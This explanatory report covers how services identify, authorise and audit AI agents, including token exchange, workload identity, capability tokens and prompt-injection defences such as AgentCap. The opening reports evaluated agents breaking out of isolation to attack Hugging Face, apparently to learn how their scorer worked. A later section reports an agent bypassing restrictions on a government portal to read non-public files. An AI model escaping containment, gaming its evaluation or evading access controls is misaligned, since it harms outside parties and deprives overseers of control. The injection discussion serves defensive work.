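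In a much larger incident in July 2026, agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. When containment fails like this, an agent's owner can't tell what the agent can do from the credentials they issued alone, and also has to consider any working credential it could find or guess.

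### What the figures count

Neither these cases nor the largest published numbers show how often agents lose or misuse credentials. Several of these numbers come from the same months as the ARTEX campaigns. Infobae reports Amazon's count of attacks on AI software, and NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* gives a count of ARTEX control panels. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a criminal product that runs on stolen AI keys, whose seller advertises its results.

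| Figure | What it counts | What is known about the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2 million in the third quarter of 2026, up from about 680,000 in the first | Attempts to exploit known flaws in AI software, as recorded by Amazon's decoys | Attempts on decoys, not breaches of real companies |
| More than 200 in 11 days | Organisations that one group targeted with ARTEX | The security company CrowdStrike confirmed further activity by the intruders at nine |
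| More than 1,600 in early November 2026 | ARTEX control panels visible on the internet | The true number is probably far higher, and a panel does not imply a victim |
| 1,072 on 199 computers | Weaknesses that the criminal seller says the tool found | The security company Bitsight could not verify the claim |

Counts of attempts are especially hard to interpret when agents make the attempts, because an agent can easily repeat a failed step thousands of times. In one run against Microsoft 365, a group using ARTEX produced more than 151,000 failed logins, at up to 2,900 a minute, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). A rise in attempts may therefore mean more attackers, or the same attackers with faster tools.

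A rate would also require the number of agents that hold credentials, which companies cannot count reliably while agents use employees' logins.

Published cases probably also overrepresent noisy attacks. ARTEX does not hide its activity by default, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre says that such tools "trade stealth for speed". A thief who logs in once with a valid token and copies a few records looks much like the application that owns the token. Even the bulk download at WorkOS did not set off the company's monitoring, and the researcher whose agent had taken the data came forward.

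## How can a service tell which agent is acting, and for whom?

When the coding agent submits its bug fix, the code host can check that the credential is valid. The kind of credential determines whether the host can also tell that an agent sent the change, which agent it was, and which developer it was working for. In impersonation, the agent uses the developer's own credential, so the host can identify only her. In delegation, the agent acts for her under its own identity, so the host can identify both.

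### What the log records

Suppose the agent changes one file at 10:04. The code host's log might look like this in each case:

| Log field | Impersonation | Delegation |
|---|---|---|
| User | dev-4821 | dev-4821 |
| Acting party | – | bug-fixer agent |
| Action | Changed a file in the billing repository | Changed a file in the billing repository |
| Authority used | Everything dev-4821 may do | Write access, until 10:10 |

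If the fix breaks the billing system, an investigator who has only the first log must ask the developer whether she or the agent made the change. The company can't block the agent without blocking her too. With the second log, the investigator can search for everything else the agent did, and the company can suspend only the agent. The code host could also apply a rule only to agents, such as requiring a colleague to review their changes.

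South divides the service's task into authenticating the agent's software and authenticating the user, and adds that the system must also capture the user's intent to delegate. Either authentication can succeed without the other. An agent may also switch between working for a user and working independently, for example when it checks every repository for outdated components each night. The log should show no user for the nightly check, because nobody asked for that particular action.

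In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) call for every consequential action to be traceable to a person, limited to what that person delegated and open to challenge afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three requirements.

### How one token can identify two parties

The main standard for delegation on the web is *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693; Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020). It lets a program trade one token for another that suits a particular service. For the coding agent, the exchange could go as follows.

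1. The developer logs in and approves the agent's request, and the agent receives a token that represents her. The standard calls this the subject token.
2. The agent obtains a token that represents itself, the actor token.
3. The agent sends both to the authorisation server, with the name of the service it wants to reach and the scope it needs.
4. The server validates both tokens and checks whether this agent may act for this developer. Her token can include a field, `may_act`, that lists who may.
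5. The server issues a new token that identifies the developer as the subject and the agent as the actor.
6. The agent presents the new token to the code host, which checks the server's signature and can log both names.

Many such tokens are JSON Web Tokens, short signed texts that anyone can decode but nobody can alter without invalidating the signature. This is a simplified example of the token from step 5:

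```json
{
  "iss": "login.acme.example",
  "sub": "dev-4821",
  "aud": "code.acme.example",
  "scope": "repo:write",
  "iat": 1796119200,
  "exp": 1796119800,
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://acme.example/agents/bug-fixer"
  },
  "cnf": {
    "jkt": "kX3v...9Qe"
  }
}
```

The issuer (`iss`) is the authorisation server, the subject (`sub`) is the developer, and the audience (`aud`) is the only service that should accept the token. The token is valid for the ten minutes between the two times, which are given in seconds since the start of 1970. The actor field (`act`) contains the agent's name, and `cnf` ties the token to a key.

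Token exchange does not guarantee delegation, because the actor token is optional and a server can issue a token without an `act` field. The agent then has a new credential for impersonating the developer. Even if the field is present, a code host that ignores it will log only the developer's name.

Another limit appears when one agent starts another. If the bug fixer starts a sub-agent to run tests, the sub-agent can exchange the token again. The new token's `act` field identifies the sub-agent and contains a second `act` field identifying the bug fixer. But the standard requires the service to base its access decision on the current actor alone and to treat earlier ones as information only. A service that distrusts an earlier agent therefore has to rely on the authorisation server to refuse the exchange.

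The token also leaves out the agent's operator, the company that configures the agent and chooses its tools. Surapani and colleagues treat the operator as a separate party because its policy may prohibit something the user requests.

### Giving a running program an identity

The name in the actor field is only as reliable as the process that assigned it. MCP adopted a procedure that lets any program register itself with a server and receive a client identifier, so a program can register as "bug-fixer" without proving that the name is accurate. South calls this procedure a critical flaw because it produces large numbers of anonymous clients.

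SPIFFE, the workload identity framework, ties a name to the circumstances in which a program runs. With SPIRE, the software most closely associated with SPIFFE, a company would give the coding agent an identity in these steps:

1. The company sets up a server that issues certificates, and it runs a small helper program on every machine.
2. The helper proves to the server which machine it is on, for instance with a document that the cloud provider has signed.
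3. An administrator registers a rule, such as "a program started from this software image, under this system account, is `spiffe://acme.example/agents/bug-fixer`".
4. When the agent starts, it asks the helper for an identity. The helper asks the operating system or the container manager what the program is, instead of asking the program for a password.
5. If the answer matches the rule, the agent receives a private key and a short-lived certificate containing its name. The helper replaces the certificate before it expires.

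The agent needs no stored secret to get started, so there is no secret to leave in a configuration file. The method works best on servers the company controls. On the developer's laptop, the company would first have to trust a machine that she can alter.

The certificate also remains correct if a malicious ticket takes over the bug fixer, because the same program is running on the same machine.

The IETF's working group on Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (WIMSE) wants such identities to work across platforms and companies. It also wants workloads to be able to pass on information about the user and the request along with their own identity. Its architecture document was still a draft in September 2026. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) applies WIMSE to agents by treating an agent as a workload with the label `ai_agent`.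 It also lists a draft on using SPIFFE identities to log in to OAuth servers, which would help standardise step 2 of the token exchange.

Standards groups are still discussing what an agent's name should refer to. OAuth's client identifiers have never clearly separated a piece of software from one running copy of it. The OAuth and WIMSE groups discussed this ambiguity at a joint session in November 2026, according to Flanagan's *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (2026). If ten copies of the bug fixer shared one identifier, a service could block a faulty version but couldn't tell which copy deleted a file. The session followed a series of meetings in which the OAuth group re-examined some of its long-standing assumptions, partly because software agents now act with less human involvement. Flanagan stresses that the proposals are at different stages and that discussion does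 not make them standards.

### Tying a token to its holder

A thief can use a stolen token even if it correctly identifies the agent and whoever the agent acts for. Two OAuth extensions prevent this by requiring the program that presents the token to prove that it holds a private key.

In DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), the agent creates a key pair and signs its token request with the private key. The authorisation server puts a fingerprint of the public key into the token, as in the `cnf` field above. With every request to the code host, the agent sends a signed statement containing the request's type, address and time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the token. The code host checks that the signature matches the key in the token. Someone who copies the token from a log can't produce the signature, and an intercepted statement doesn't work for a different request.

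Mutual TLS does much the same through the encrypted connection. Normally only the server presents a certificate when a connection opens, but here the agent presents one too, and the token contains the fingerprint of the agent's certificate. This suits an agent that already has a SPIFFE certificate, while DPoP suits programs without certificates and connections that an intermediary decrypts.

Either extension would have made the tokens stolen from Salesloft Drift useless to anyone who had not also taken the keys. Neither helps if a malicious ticket causes the agent to make the request itself. A service can use a DPoP key to check that the program using a token is the one that obtained it, but not to establish who the agent is, since any program can create such a key.

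### Crossing from one company to another

This is easiest when one company runs the login system, the agent and the service. But the coding agent's ticket system may belong to an outside supplier with its own authorisation server. Under ordinary OAuth, the developer would have to approve the agent separately at each supplier, and her employer might never learn what she had approved.

The Identity Assertion grant, an IETF draft, moves that decision to the employer. The agent sends the company's identity provider, the system that handles staff logins, proof that the developer has logged in. If company policy allows this agent to use the ticket system for her, the provider returns a signed grant addressed to the supplier's authorisation server. The agent exchanges the grant there for an ordinary access token. Help Net Security's *Traefik Labs brings independent verification to AI agent governance*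 (2026) points out that the agent can receive less access than the person has, because the grant identifies both.

The grant was still a draft in September 2026, but vendors had begun to build on it. Okta bases its Cross App Access feature on it, and Traefik Labs, which sells gateway software, reports that it has tested the full exchange with Okta's system and with one that companies can host themselves. The method works only if the supplier already trusts the customer's identity provider, and a shop has no such arrangement with each of its shoppers.

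*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, by South, Marro and other co-authors, proposed a more general scheme in January 2025. It builds on the identity token that a user already gets when she logs in to a website with an account from another service. An agent token adds a description of the agent, including its capabilities and known limits. A delegation token links the user's token to the agent's and sets out what the agent may do for this user and for how long. The paper also suggests translating permissions from ordinary language into structured rules that a person can inspect.

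This proposal gives the service much more information about the agent than RFC 8693 does. A bank could, for example, refuse agents that nobody has tested for handling payments. But someone has to vouch for the description, and a maker describing its own agent has a reason to make it sound safe. The delegation token also can't show that the agent understood its instructions.

### Decentralised identifiers and verifiable credentials

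Some proposals try to avoid the need for a shared identity provider. A verifiable credential is a signed statement that its holder can store and present to anyone. The developer's employer could issue one stating that the bug fixer may read her tickets until Friday, and the supplier could check it with the employer's public key. A decentralised identifier is a name that its owner can create without applying to a central registry, and that others can use to find the owner's public keys.

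The case for signed credentials is strongest where two organisations have no prior connection. The agent can carry its evidence with it, and the service can check the signature without contacting the issuer. Some formats let the holder reveal only part of a credential, for example showing that an employer authorised the agent without naming the developer.

However, a valid signature helps only if the service knows which issuers to trust, so somebody must still maintain a list of them. A decentralised identifier by itself shows only that whoever is using it controls the same key as before, and anyone can create thousands of them. To check whether the employer has since withdrawn a credential, a service must usually consult an up-to-date status list, which removes much of the benefit of checking offline. Replacing login systems that already work is also expensive, which may be one reason why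 more of NIST's respondents favoured adapting existing standards than replacing them.

Verifiable credentials seem more useful for agents than decentralised identifiers. A company could adopt the credentials without the identifiers, because an issuer can sign them with an ordinary private key and publish the matching public key on its website.

### Amazon and Meta's shopping agent

Amazon's dispute with Meta shows what happens when no shared method of identifying agents is in use. On 8 September 2026, Meta released Muse, an agent that can shop, send email and book appointments for its user. Amazon began blocking it on the night of 20 September, after Meta declined a request to remove Amazon from the service, according to The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026). Shoppers who used Muse on the site saw warnings that an unauthorised agent was violating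 Amazon's conditions of use.

Amazon objects that Meta never asked for access, that Muse does not identify itself while browsing, and that it appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Muse can also open account pages and order histories when a customer tells it to, according to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall*. Amazon believes that applications that buy from other businesses should operate openly and accept a business's decision not to take part. It compares them to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, where businesses normally have to opt in.

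Meta's answer describes Muse's security measures. Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site* quotes Meta's announcement that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods" and uses them from secure storage. Meta also says Muse asks its user to confirm sensitive actions, and a monitoring agent called Sentinel must approve anything Muse sends online.

Both companies could be right about the facts. Keeping a password away from the language model protects the password if someone tricks the model or its transcript leaks. But Amazon still receives what looks like a login by the customer, so from Amazon's side the agent is impersonating the customer, however carefully Meta stores the password.

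Amazon's terms now require agents to identify themselves with a line of text in each web request, but Muse does not send this line. Any program can send it or leave it out, and an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine compares the requirement to asking people to state their names at an unmonitored door. The IETF's Web Bot Auth group is working on a stronger method, in which automated visitors to websites authenticate cryptographically (Flanagan, 2026, *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*). A signature could establish that a request came from Muse, but not that a particular customer had asked for a particular purchase.

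Better identification would also make Muse easier to block, so an agent's maker has a commercial reason to avoid it while shops may refuse agents at will. Amazon has commercial reasons for the block as well as security ones. A shopping agent might bypass its adverts, which bring in $68.6 billion, nearly a tenth of its yearly revenue. Advertising and search results were two of the main issues in talks about ending the block, according to *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* (Herrera, 2026). The companies had not reached a deal by 25 November, and both declined to comment. Amazon's own tool for buying from other shops identifies itself but lets brands opt out, whereas Amazon wants Meta to follow an opt-in rule.

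American law has not settled whether the user or the agent is accessing a system when an agent acts on a user's behalf. Amazon sued another AI company, Perplexity, over a shopping agent in 2025, and a federal appeals court vacated a preliminary injunction in August 2026. Legal 500's *Governing The Agents We Build And Defending Against The Ones We Don’t* (2026) cites the case as evidence of how unsettled the question is. If the user is the one accessing the system, the agent resembles a browser, and the customer's own right to use the shop matters most. Amazon could still argue that the customer has broken its terms of use.

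### What national identity systems can establish

Governments face the same questions when an agent applies for a benefit or renews a licence. On 11 November 2026 Marie Eichholtzer, a digital specialist at the World Bank, rated how well existing public systems can answer them. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports her ratings:

| What a service needs to know | Rating |
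|---|---|
| Is the person approving the action who she claims to be? | Strong |
| On whose behalf is the agent acting? | Partial |
| May this person represent this company? | Weak |
| Does this specific action fall within the agent's authority? | To be built |

These are broad judgements from a webinar, and conditions vary between countries. But the order makes sense, because governments built national identity systems to recognise people. A register of citizens doesn't need to record that a woman may file taxes for her father, or that an agent may renew her trade licence but not close her business.

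Eichholtzer wants every grant to identify three parties: the principal, the person who gave the authority and the party who will act. Each grant would also state the permitted acts and their limits, whether several people must act jointly, whether the grant is still valid and whether the actor may pass it on. The example token covers only some of this. It identifies a principal and an actor, but it has no separate field for a parent who authorises an agent on behalf of a child, and it doesn't state whether the agent may delegate further.

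A service can keep its own record of who may act for whom, check with an official source, or accept signed evidence such as a verifiable credential. In Finland, online services can use the government's Suomi.fi e-Authorizations system to check in real time whether one person may act for another. An official source can report a withdrawal at once, but it has to be online and its operator sees every query. A signed credential avoids both problems but may be out of date.

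The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications standards, launched a group on identity for humans and agents in July 2026 with the backing of 54 governments. The group can't issue standards itself and passes its reports to bodies that can. It scheduled its first in-person meeting for 30 November in Paris and asked governments to contribute examples from public services. The World Bank advises countries to try one transaction, from the grant of authority to its withdrawal, rather than wait for the group's results. Some governments already have agents in service, including Ukraine, whose agent lets citizens request an income certificate through a chat.

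### Following an action through sub-agents

A token identifies the parties to one request. Finding out later why the request was made requires records from everyone involved. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe a user who asks for a cheap flight. Her agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and she ends up with a business-class ticket that she can't cancel. Without linked records, she can't tell which agent made the mistake or whom to ask for a refund.

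They propose that each party record its own part and pass a shared context along with each request. The context contains an identifier for the whole task, references to earlier events, and the identities of the acting party and of whoever it is acting for. For the coding agent, the records might look like this:

| Record | Written by | Contents | Refers back to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer's application | She asks for a fix to the ticket and approves write access | – |
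| 2 | Bug-fixer agent | Hands the testing to a sub-agent, with the authority it passes on | 1 |
| 3 | Test sub-agent | Asks the code host to change a test file | 2 |
| 4 | Code host | Accepts or refuses the change, and under which rule | 3 |

Each record also needs a timestamp, its writer's signature and the permissions in force at the time, since these may later change. Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* adds the policy version, any human approval, and the documents and messages the agent read before it acted. That last item matters most after a prompt injection, when the parties and permissions may all be valid and the cause can be found only in the text the agent read, such as a ticket.

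An agent that keeps its own log could change it later, so Kühlewind and Birkholz separate the store of records from the agent. For stronger evidence, parties can submit records to a transparency log, which makes later changes detectable. Traefik's product keeps the records in the customer's storage and sends such a log only a fingerprint of each one, a short value that changes if anyone alters the record. Independent witnesses confirm the state of the log, so if its operator later rewrites or shortens it, it will no longer match what they confirmed.

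Tamper evidence can reveal later changes to a record, but it can't show that the record was true when it was written. It also can't restore a missing record, although a mismatch between two parties' records may expose the gap. For example, an investigator could spot a gap if record 4 refers to a request that the sub-agent never logged.

These methods work less well when an agent goes somewhere it shouldn't. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching spending on medicines got around access restrictions on an Australian government portal and read non-public files. The agency concerned did not hear of it until 10 September. A portal not designed for agents won't check for an audit context, and an agent that bypasses its restrictions may not send one.

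The IETF has not yet adopted this work. In May, Kühlewind requested a session towards forming a working group (*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, 2026). Thomas Fossati objected on a mailing list that there was "quite a lot of overlap" with WIMSE, OAuth and other groups (*New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*, 2026). The IETF declined the request on 6 July, but AUDIT got a session at IETF 127, the November meeting in San Francisco.

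The IETF agenda gave five minutes each to use cases from consumers, from companies that set up cloud systems, and from the auditing of speech and text, then half an hour to open discussion of the scope and charter of a possible group. It ruled out presentations of draft solutions, so the participants were still discussing what problem such a group should solve. The architecture was an individual proposal without formal standing when Kühlewind and Birkholz last revised it in September.

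### The privacy objection

Records that link a request to an agent, a person and a purpose would also be useful for surveillance. Flanagan describes someone who asks an agent for a flight that accommodates a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out. That request reveals much more than a list of the airline websites she visited would. If services could connect her agents' activities with one another and with her, they might learn about her health, finances and plans, although none of them needed all of that information.

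Flanagan accepts that a service can identify the software without identifying the user, and that an agent can prove its authority for an action without revealing who gave it. But she worries that the information services exchange in order to trust an agent could identify the person anyway. A signature that establishes only that the agent is Muse reveals little about the customer, since more than 10 million people had set up Muse by October. A permanent identifier for one customer's copy of Muse, however, would let shops combine their records about that customer.

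Login systems already offer a partial remedy by giving each service a different identifier for the same user. The issuer can still link these identifiers if a court or a refund claim requires it, but the services can't link them without other information. The same approach could work for agents, and detailed records of intent could stay with the user or her agent's operator until there is a dispute. The issuer would then know a great deal about her, so this shifts some of the risk instead of removing it.

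Another reply is that somebody must be able to identify who is responsible when an agent spends money or discloses a secret. Flanagan considers liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents, but notes that different purposes require different information and some don't require identifying the agent at all. A website that wants to limit traffic may only need to count requests, whereas a bank transferring money needs to know whose account it is and whether that person authorised the payment. Even if each shop sees a different identifier, a shop that delivers a parcel will usually have a name and address, which it could match with another shop's records.

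## How narrowly can an agent's authority be limited?

Even if the code host can identify both the bug-fixer agent and the developer it works for, the agent may have far more authority than its task requires. Unless the code host applies a further limit, the `repo:write` scope covers every repository the developer can change.

Scopes are coarse because each one is a fixed label, which can't include a value that changes from task to task, such as a file name or a recipient. The operator of the authorisation server could define more labels, but a company with 200 repositories and five kinds of operation would need 1,000 to cover every combination, and many more to distinguish the folders within each repository. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell explain in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* that scopes are enough for a request to read someone's profile, but not for one to transfer 45 euros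 to a particular merchant.

### Limiting where a token works

One way to narrow a token is to restrict its audience, the service that should accept it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the July 2026 revision of the protocol's rules on access, makes this compulsory for agents and servers that follow it. When the coding agent asks for a token to use with the ticket system, its request must include the address of that system's MCP server:

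```
resource=https://tickets.example/mcp
```

The authorisation server should then issue a token for that address only, and the ticket server must check that the token was issued for it. If the ticket server's operator is dishonest and tries the token at the code host's MCP server, that server must reject it. An MCP server must not forward the agent's token to the service behind it, so it needs a separate credential for that service.

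The rule has gaps. Agents must send the address even to authorisation servers that don't support the field, and those servers may issue tokens without the restriction. MCP also makes authorisation optional. An MCP server that runs as a local program on the developer's laptop should take its credentials from the environment instead of using this procedure, and people tend to leave static keys there. A token's audience limits only where it works, so the ticket server will still return every customer's tickets if the scope allows it.

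The same revision discourages the self-registration procedure that South called a critical flaw and keeps it only for older authorisation servers. The preferred method identifies an agent by a web address where its maker publishes a description of it, so a program can no longer identify itself just by choosing a name such as "bug-fixer".

### Describing the permitted action

Rich Authorization Requests replace the label with a structured description. The agent sends a field called `authorization_details`, which for the bug fix might contain this:

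```json
[
  {
    "type": "repository",
    "identifier": "billing",
    "actions": ["read"]
  },
  {
    "type": "repository",
    "identifier": "billing",
    "actions": ["write"],
    "paths": ["src/invoices/"]
  }
]
```

The agent is asking to read the whole billing repository but to change files in only one folder. The authorisation server uses the description to ask the developer for consent, and it must refuse any request containing a type or field it does not recognise. `identifier` and `actions` are common fields suggested in the standard, while this imaginary code host defined `paths` itself.

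The request needs two objects because an object covers every combination of the values it lists. A single object listing "read" and "write" alongside two folders would allow both actions in both folders. Merging the objects could therefore give the agent more access than intended.

The standard's flexibility makes requests hard to compare. Permission to write may include permission to read in one service but not in another. Lodderstedt and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard way to determine which of two arbitrary requests is broader. So if the bug fixer requests a narrower token for a sub-agent, the authorisation server needs service-specific rules to check that the new token is narrower.

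### Tying authority to one transaction

A request often passes through several internal services, and each may need to check what the original caller was allowed to do. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) proposes a signed token that lasts minutes or less and describes one transaction.

Suppose the developer's company runs its own support system. The agent sends its reply to the system's entry point with an ordinary access token. The entry point exchanges that for a transaction token, and the services that format and send the reply receive the new token instead. Its main contents might be:

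```json
{
  "sub": "dev-4821",
  "aud": "acme.example",
  "scope": "ticket.reply",
  "tctx": {
    "ticket": "311",
    "recipient": "customer-208"
  }
}
```

An attacker who takes over the formatting service can't replace the recipient in the token without invalidating the signature. The mail service still has to compare the recipient in the token with the address on the message, because checking the signature doesn't confirm that they match.

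Transaction tokens work within one trust domain, a group of systems that share security policies and a single service that issues the tokens. They therefore do not cover an outside supplier's ticket system. They also protect the agent's original request from alteration even if that request is wrong, for example because a malicious ticket got the agent to name the wrong recipient.

By August 2026 the IETF's OAuth working group had reached consensus on the draft, which it planned to submit for approval in December. A separate IETF draft would extend these tokens to chains of agents. Whenever one agent hands work to another, the issuing service would replace the token with one that has updated information about the chain but keeps the original user and actor.

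### Narrowing a token without asking the issuer

In all these schemes, a server has to issue the narrower token. Macaroons, a token format Birgisson and co-authors presented in 2014, let anyone who holds a token narrow it without contacting the issuer. They rely on HMAC, a function that computes a short code from a secret key and a piece of text. Anyone with the key can recompute the code, but someone who has only the text and its code can't work out the key or produce the correct code for a different text.

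The code host begins with a secret key K and an identifier for the token. It computes a first signature, and each restriction then produces a new one:

```
s0 = HMAC(K,  identifier)
s1 = HMAC(s0, restriction 1)
s2 = HMAC(s1, restriction 2)
```

The token contains the identifier, the list of restrictions and only the latest signature. To check the token, the code host repeats the calculation from K and compares the result with the signature it received. It then tests the request against every restriction, and rejects the request if any restriction is not met or if it does not recognize one.

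The following table shows two delegations, from the developer's application to the bug fixer and from the bug fixer to a sub-agent that repairs tests.

| Holder | Restrictions in the token | Signature in the token |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's application | None | s0 = HMAC(K, "dev-4821, token 77") |
| Bug-fixer agent | repository = billing | s1 = HMAC(s0, "repository = billing") |
| Test sub-agent | repository = billing; path starts with tests/ | s2 = HMAC(s1, "path starts with tests/") |

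The bug fixer can add the folder restriction because it has s1, the key for the next calculation. The sub-agent can change `tests/invoice.py`. If it tries to change `src/invoice.py`, the signature is correct but the request violates the second restriction.

If the sub-agent deletes the second restriction and sends the rest of the token, the code host calculates s1, which does not match the s2 in the token. The sub-agent would need s1 to make the shorter token valid, but it can't calculate s1 from s2. Adding a third restriction, "path may be anything", would achieve nothing because the code host would still enforce the second.

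This protection depends on the bug fixer passing on only the narrower token. If it leaves its own token in a shared folder, the sub-agent can use that instead. A macaroon is a bearer token, so anyone who steals one can do whatever its restrictions permit. Verifying a macaroon requires K, so any service that can verify one can also create one with no restrictions.

Biscuit tokens remove that last weakness by using public-key signatures. The issuer signs the token's first block, which contains a new public key, and gives the holder the matching private key. To narrow the token, the holder uses that private key to sign an additional block containing another new public key, then passes on the token with only the newest private key. A service can verify the whole chain with only the issuer's public key, which doesn't let it issue tokens. Biscuit also has its own logic language for restrictions,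 whereas macaroons leave the wording to each service. Biscuit tokens are larger than macaroons because every block has its own key and signature.

### One token for each tool call

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) goes further and issues a token for each approved tool call. A policy engine outside the language model decides whether to allow a proposed call. If the call is allowed, the engine signs a token that specifies the agent, action, resource, session, stated purpose, expiry time and number of permitted calls. A gateway checks the token before passing the call to an MCP server. In the paper's sample banking policy, an agent can make one payment within 30 seconds, and only if it already holds permission to check the balance.

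An agent can delegate a token to another agent under these conditions, where the marked letters belong to the new token:

```
a' = a    same action
r' = r    same resource
b' ≤ b    no more calls
e' ≤ e    no later expiry
d' < d    fewer further delegations
```

This rule is less flexible than a macaroon in that the action and resource have to stay the same. A bug fixer with write access to the billing repository could not use it to confine its sub-agent to the tests folder. The bug fixer could give the sub-agent less time or fewer calls, or add a limit on the sequence of steps. To restrict the sub-agent to a single folder, the policy engine would have to issue it a separate token.

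But AgentCap can also check where a value came from. The person writing the policy marks some sources as trusted, including the user's instructions, and some arguments as sensitive, such as the recipient of a payment. If the recipient's account number appears only in an untrusted document, the policy engine refuses the payment. A macaroon that permitted payments in general would allow this one, because the code that checks restrictions has no record of where the agent found the number.

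Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two public benchmarks for prompt injection. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks in banking, travel, workplace chat and office work, and 949 cases in which an attacker has planted instructions. InjecAgent has 1,054 cases with attacks, and Suresh and Gao added 51 without attacks.

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks, without and with AgentCap | User's task completed under attack, without and with | Loss on tasks without attacks |
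|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 62.2% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 65.4% | 5.9 points |

The fall in successful attacks is large enough to be convincing on these benchmarks. The losses in the last column are less certain, because they amount to only three to seven tasks and Suresh and Gao ran each condition once. Some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o targeted the text of the agent's answer, which a check on tool calls does not cover. Others used arguments or data fields that the policy had failed to mark.

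A smaller test compared AgentCap with a system that limited only how long a permission lasted and how often the agent could use it. That system let eight calls through before the agent reached its usage limit, while AgentCap blocked all three malicious calls. A short expiry time limits how long an attacker can misuse a token, but many attacks need only one call.

The zeros in the table also depend on favourable conditions. Suresh and Gao wrote each AgentDojo policy by hand from the tool descriptions and the descriptions of the benchmark's user tasks. They fixed the policies before testing and included no rules aimed at particular attacks, but they knew what the agent would be asked to do, whereas a company that gives its developers a general coding agent does not know this. The attacks also came from existing benchmarks, whereas an attacker who knew the policy could look for a field that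 its author had forgotten.

### Who decides what a task needs

An administrator can write such a policy for an agent with a few fixed jobs. The banking policy in AgentCap covers 11 capabilities and six workflows, few enough for a person to review. If an agent accepts any request, someone or something has to work out the permissions for each new task.

Progent, a system that Shi and co-authors introduced in 2025, checks each tool call and its arguments against explicit rules. A language model can write these rules from the user's request. According to Zhou and Zhang, the system requires approval before it expands the agent's permissions, so text that the agent reads during a task can't expand them unnoticed.

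Suresh and Gao ran Progent on AgentDojo and let the agent's own model write the rules. With GPT-4o and no attacks, the agent completed 68.0% of the tasks under Progent and 78.4% under AgentCap, a difference of ten tasks. Under attack, it completed 59.6% with Progent and 74.9% with AgentCap. They also report more successful attacks with Progent than with AgentCap. Progent's rules often blocked legitimate calls because they permitted only argument values the model could predict from the request. For example, a rule that allows email only to addresses in the developer's message would block a reply to an address stored in the ticket system.

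This comparison comes from the makers of a competing system. People who had read the task descriptions wrote AgentCap's rules, while a model wrote Progent's as each task arrived. Some of the gap may therefore reflect who wrote the rules rather than how well each system enforces them.

It also matters when a model writes the rules. If it writes them before the agent has read any outside text, an attacker can't influence them, but the model doesn't yet know which files or addresses the task will involve. If it waits until the agent has gathered some information, it can write more accurate rules, but the text it relies on may include an attacker's instructions. Of the systems Zhou and Zhang describe, Conseca derives its policy only from context that someone has designated as trusted, while DRIFT predicts a sequence of tool calls and can revise it during the task.

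MiniScope, which Zhu and co-authors also introduced in 2025, selects permissions that cover the calls in the agent's plan. If the plan is to read a ticket, change a repository and send a reply, the agent doesn't need permission to read the developer's mailbox. However, MiniScope can choose only among existing permissions, so if the code host offers nothing narrower than `repo:write`, MiniScope has to select that.

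Users can make some of these decisions too, but not hundreds of them. A system called Janus first applies the user's standing rules. It passes any call that the rules don't approve to a permission assistant, which can ask the user. Other researchers try to predict what a user would agree to share, which can reduce the number of questions, but a prediction is only weak evidence that the user consented.

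### Choosing a plan that needs less

Fitting permissions closely to a plan does not help much if the plan is needlessly intrusive. Zhou and Zhang therefore argue that least privilege begins with the choice of plan. They express this as a condition:

```
choose π from Π_q(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G
```

Here g is the goal, q is the minimum acceptable quality, and Π_q(g) is the set of plans that achieve the goal with at least that quality. A(π) is the set of permissions that plan π requires, and G is the set of permissions in the current grant. The agent should look for a plan in Π_q(g) that requires only permissions in G.

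Suppose that G contains permission to read the ticket, change the billing repository and reply to the customer. The coding agent has two ways to fix the bug. Reproducing it on the laptop satisfies the condition, but uploading the customer's error log requires a permission outside G. A tool that checked only the second plan might correctly report that the plan requires the upload. The developer would then get a request for permission to disclose customer data, even though the bug could have been fixed without disclosing it.

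If no adequate plan fits the grant, Zhou and Zhang suggest that the agent propose a specific addition to it, offer a more modest result or ask the user to clarify the goal. If several plans fit, the agent should compare the access, disclosure, cost and user effort each requires. There may be no single best plan. For example, one could require reading sensitive files on the laptop and another sending less sensitive files to an outside company, and employers would reasonably differ over which they prefer.

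The condition accomplishes little when the grant is broad. If G includes everything the developer can do, both plans satisfy it, and only the comparison between them favours the local one. When the agent must explore before it can tell what a plan requires, Zhou and Zhang propose authorising limited exploration first. But reading alone can do harm, as it did in NordLayer's case.

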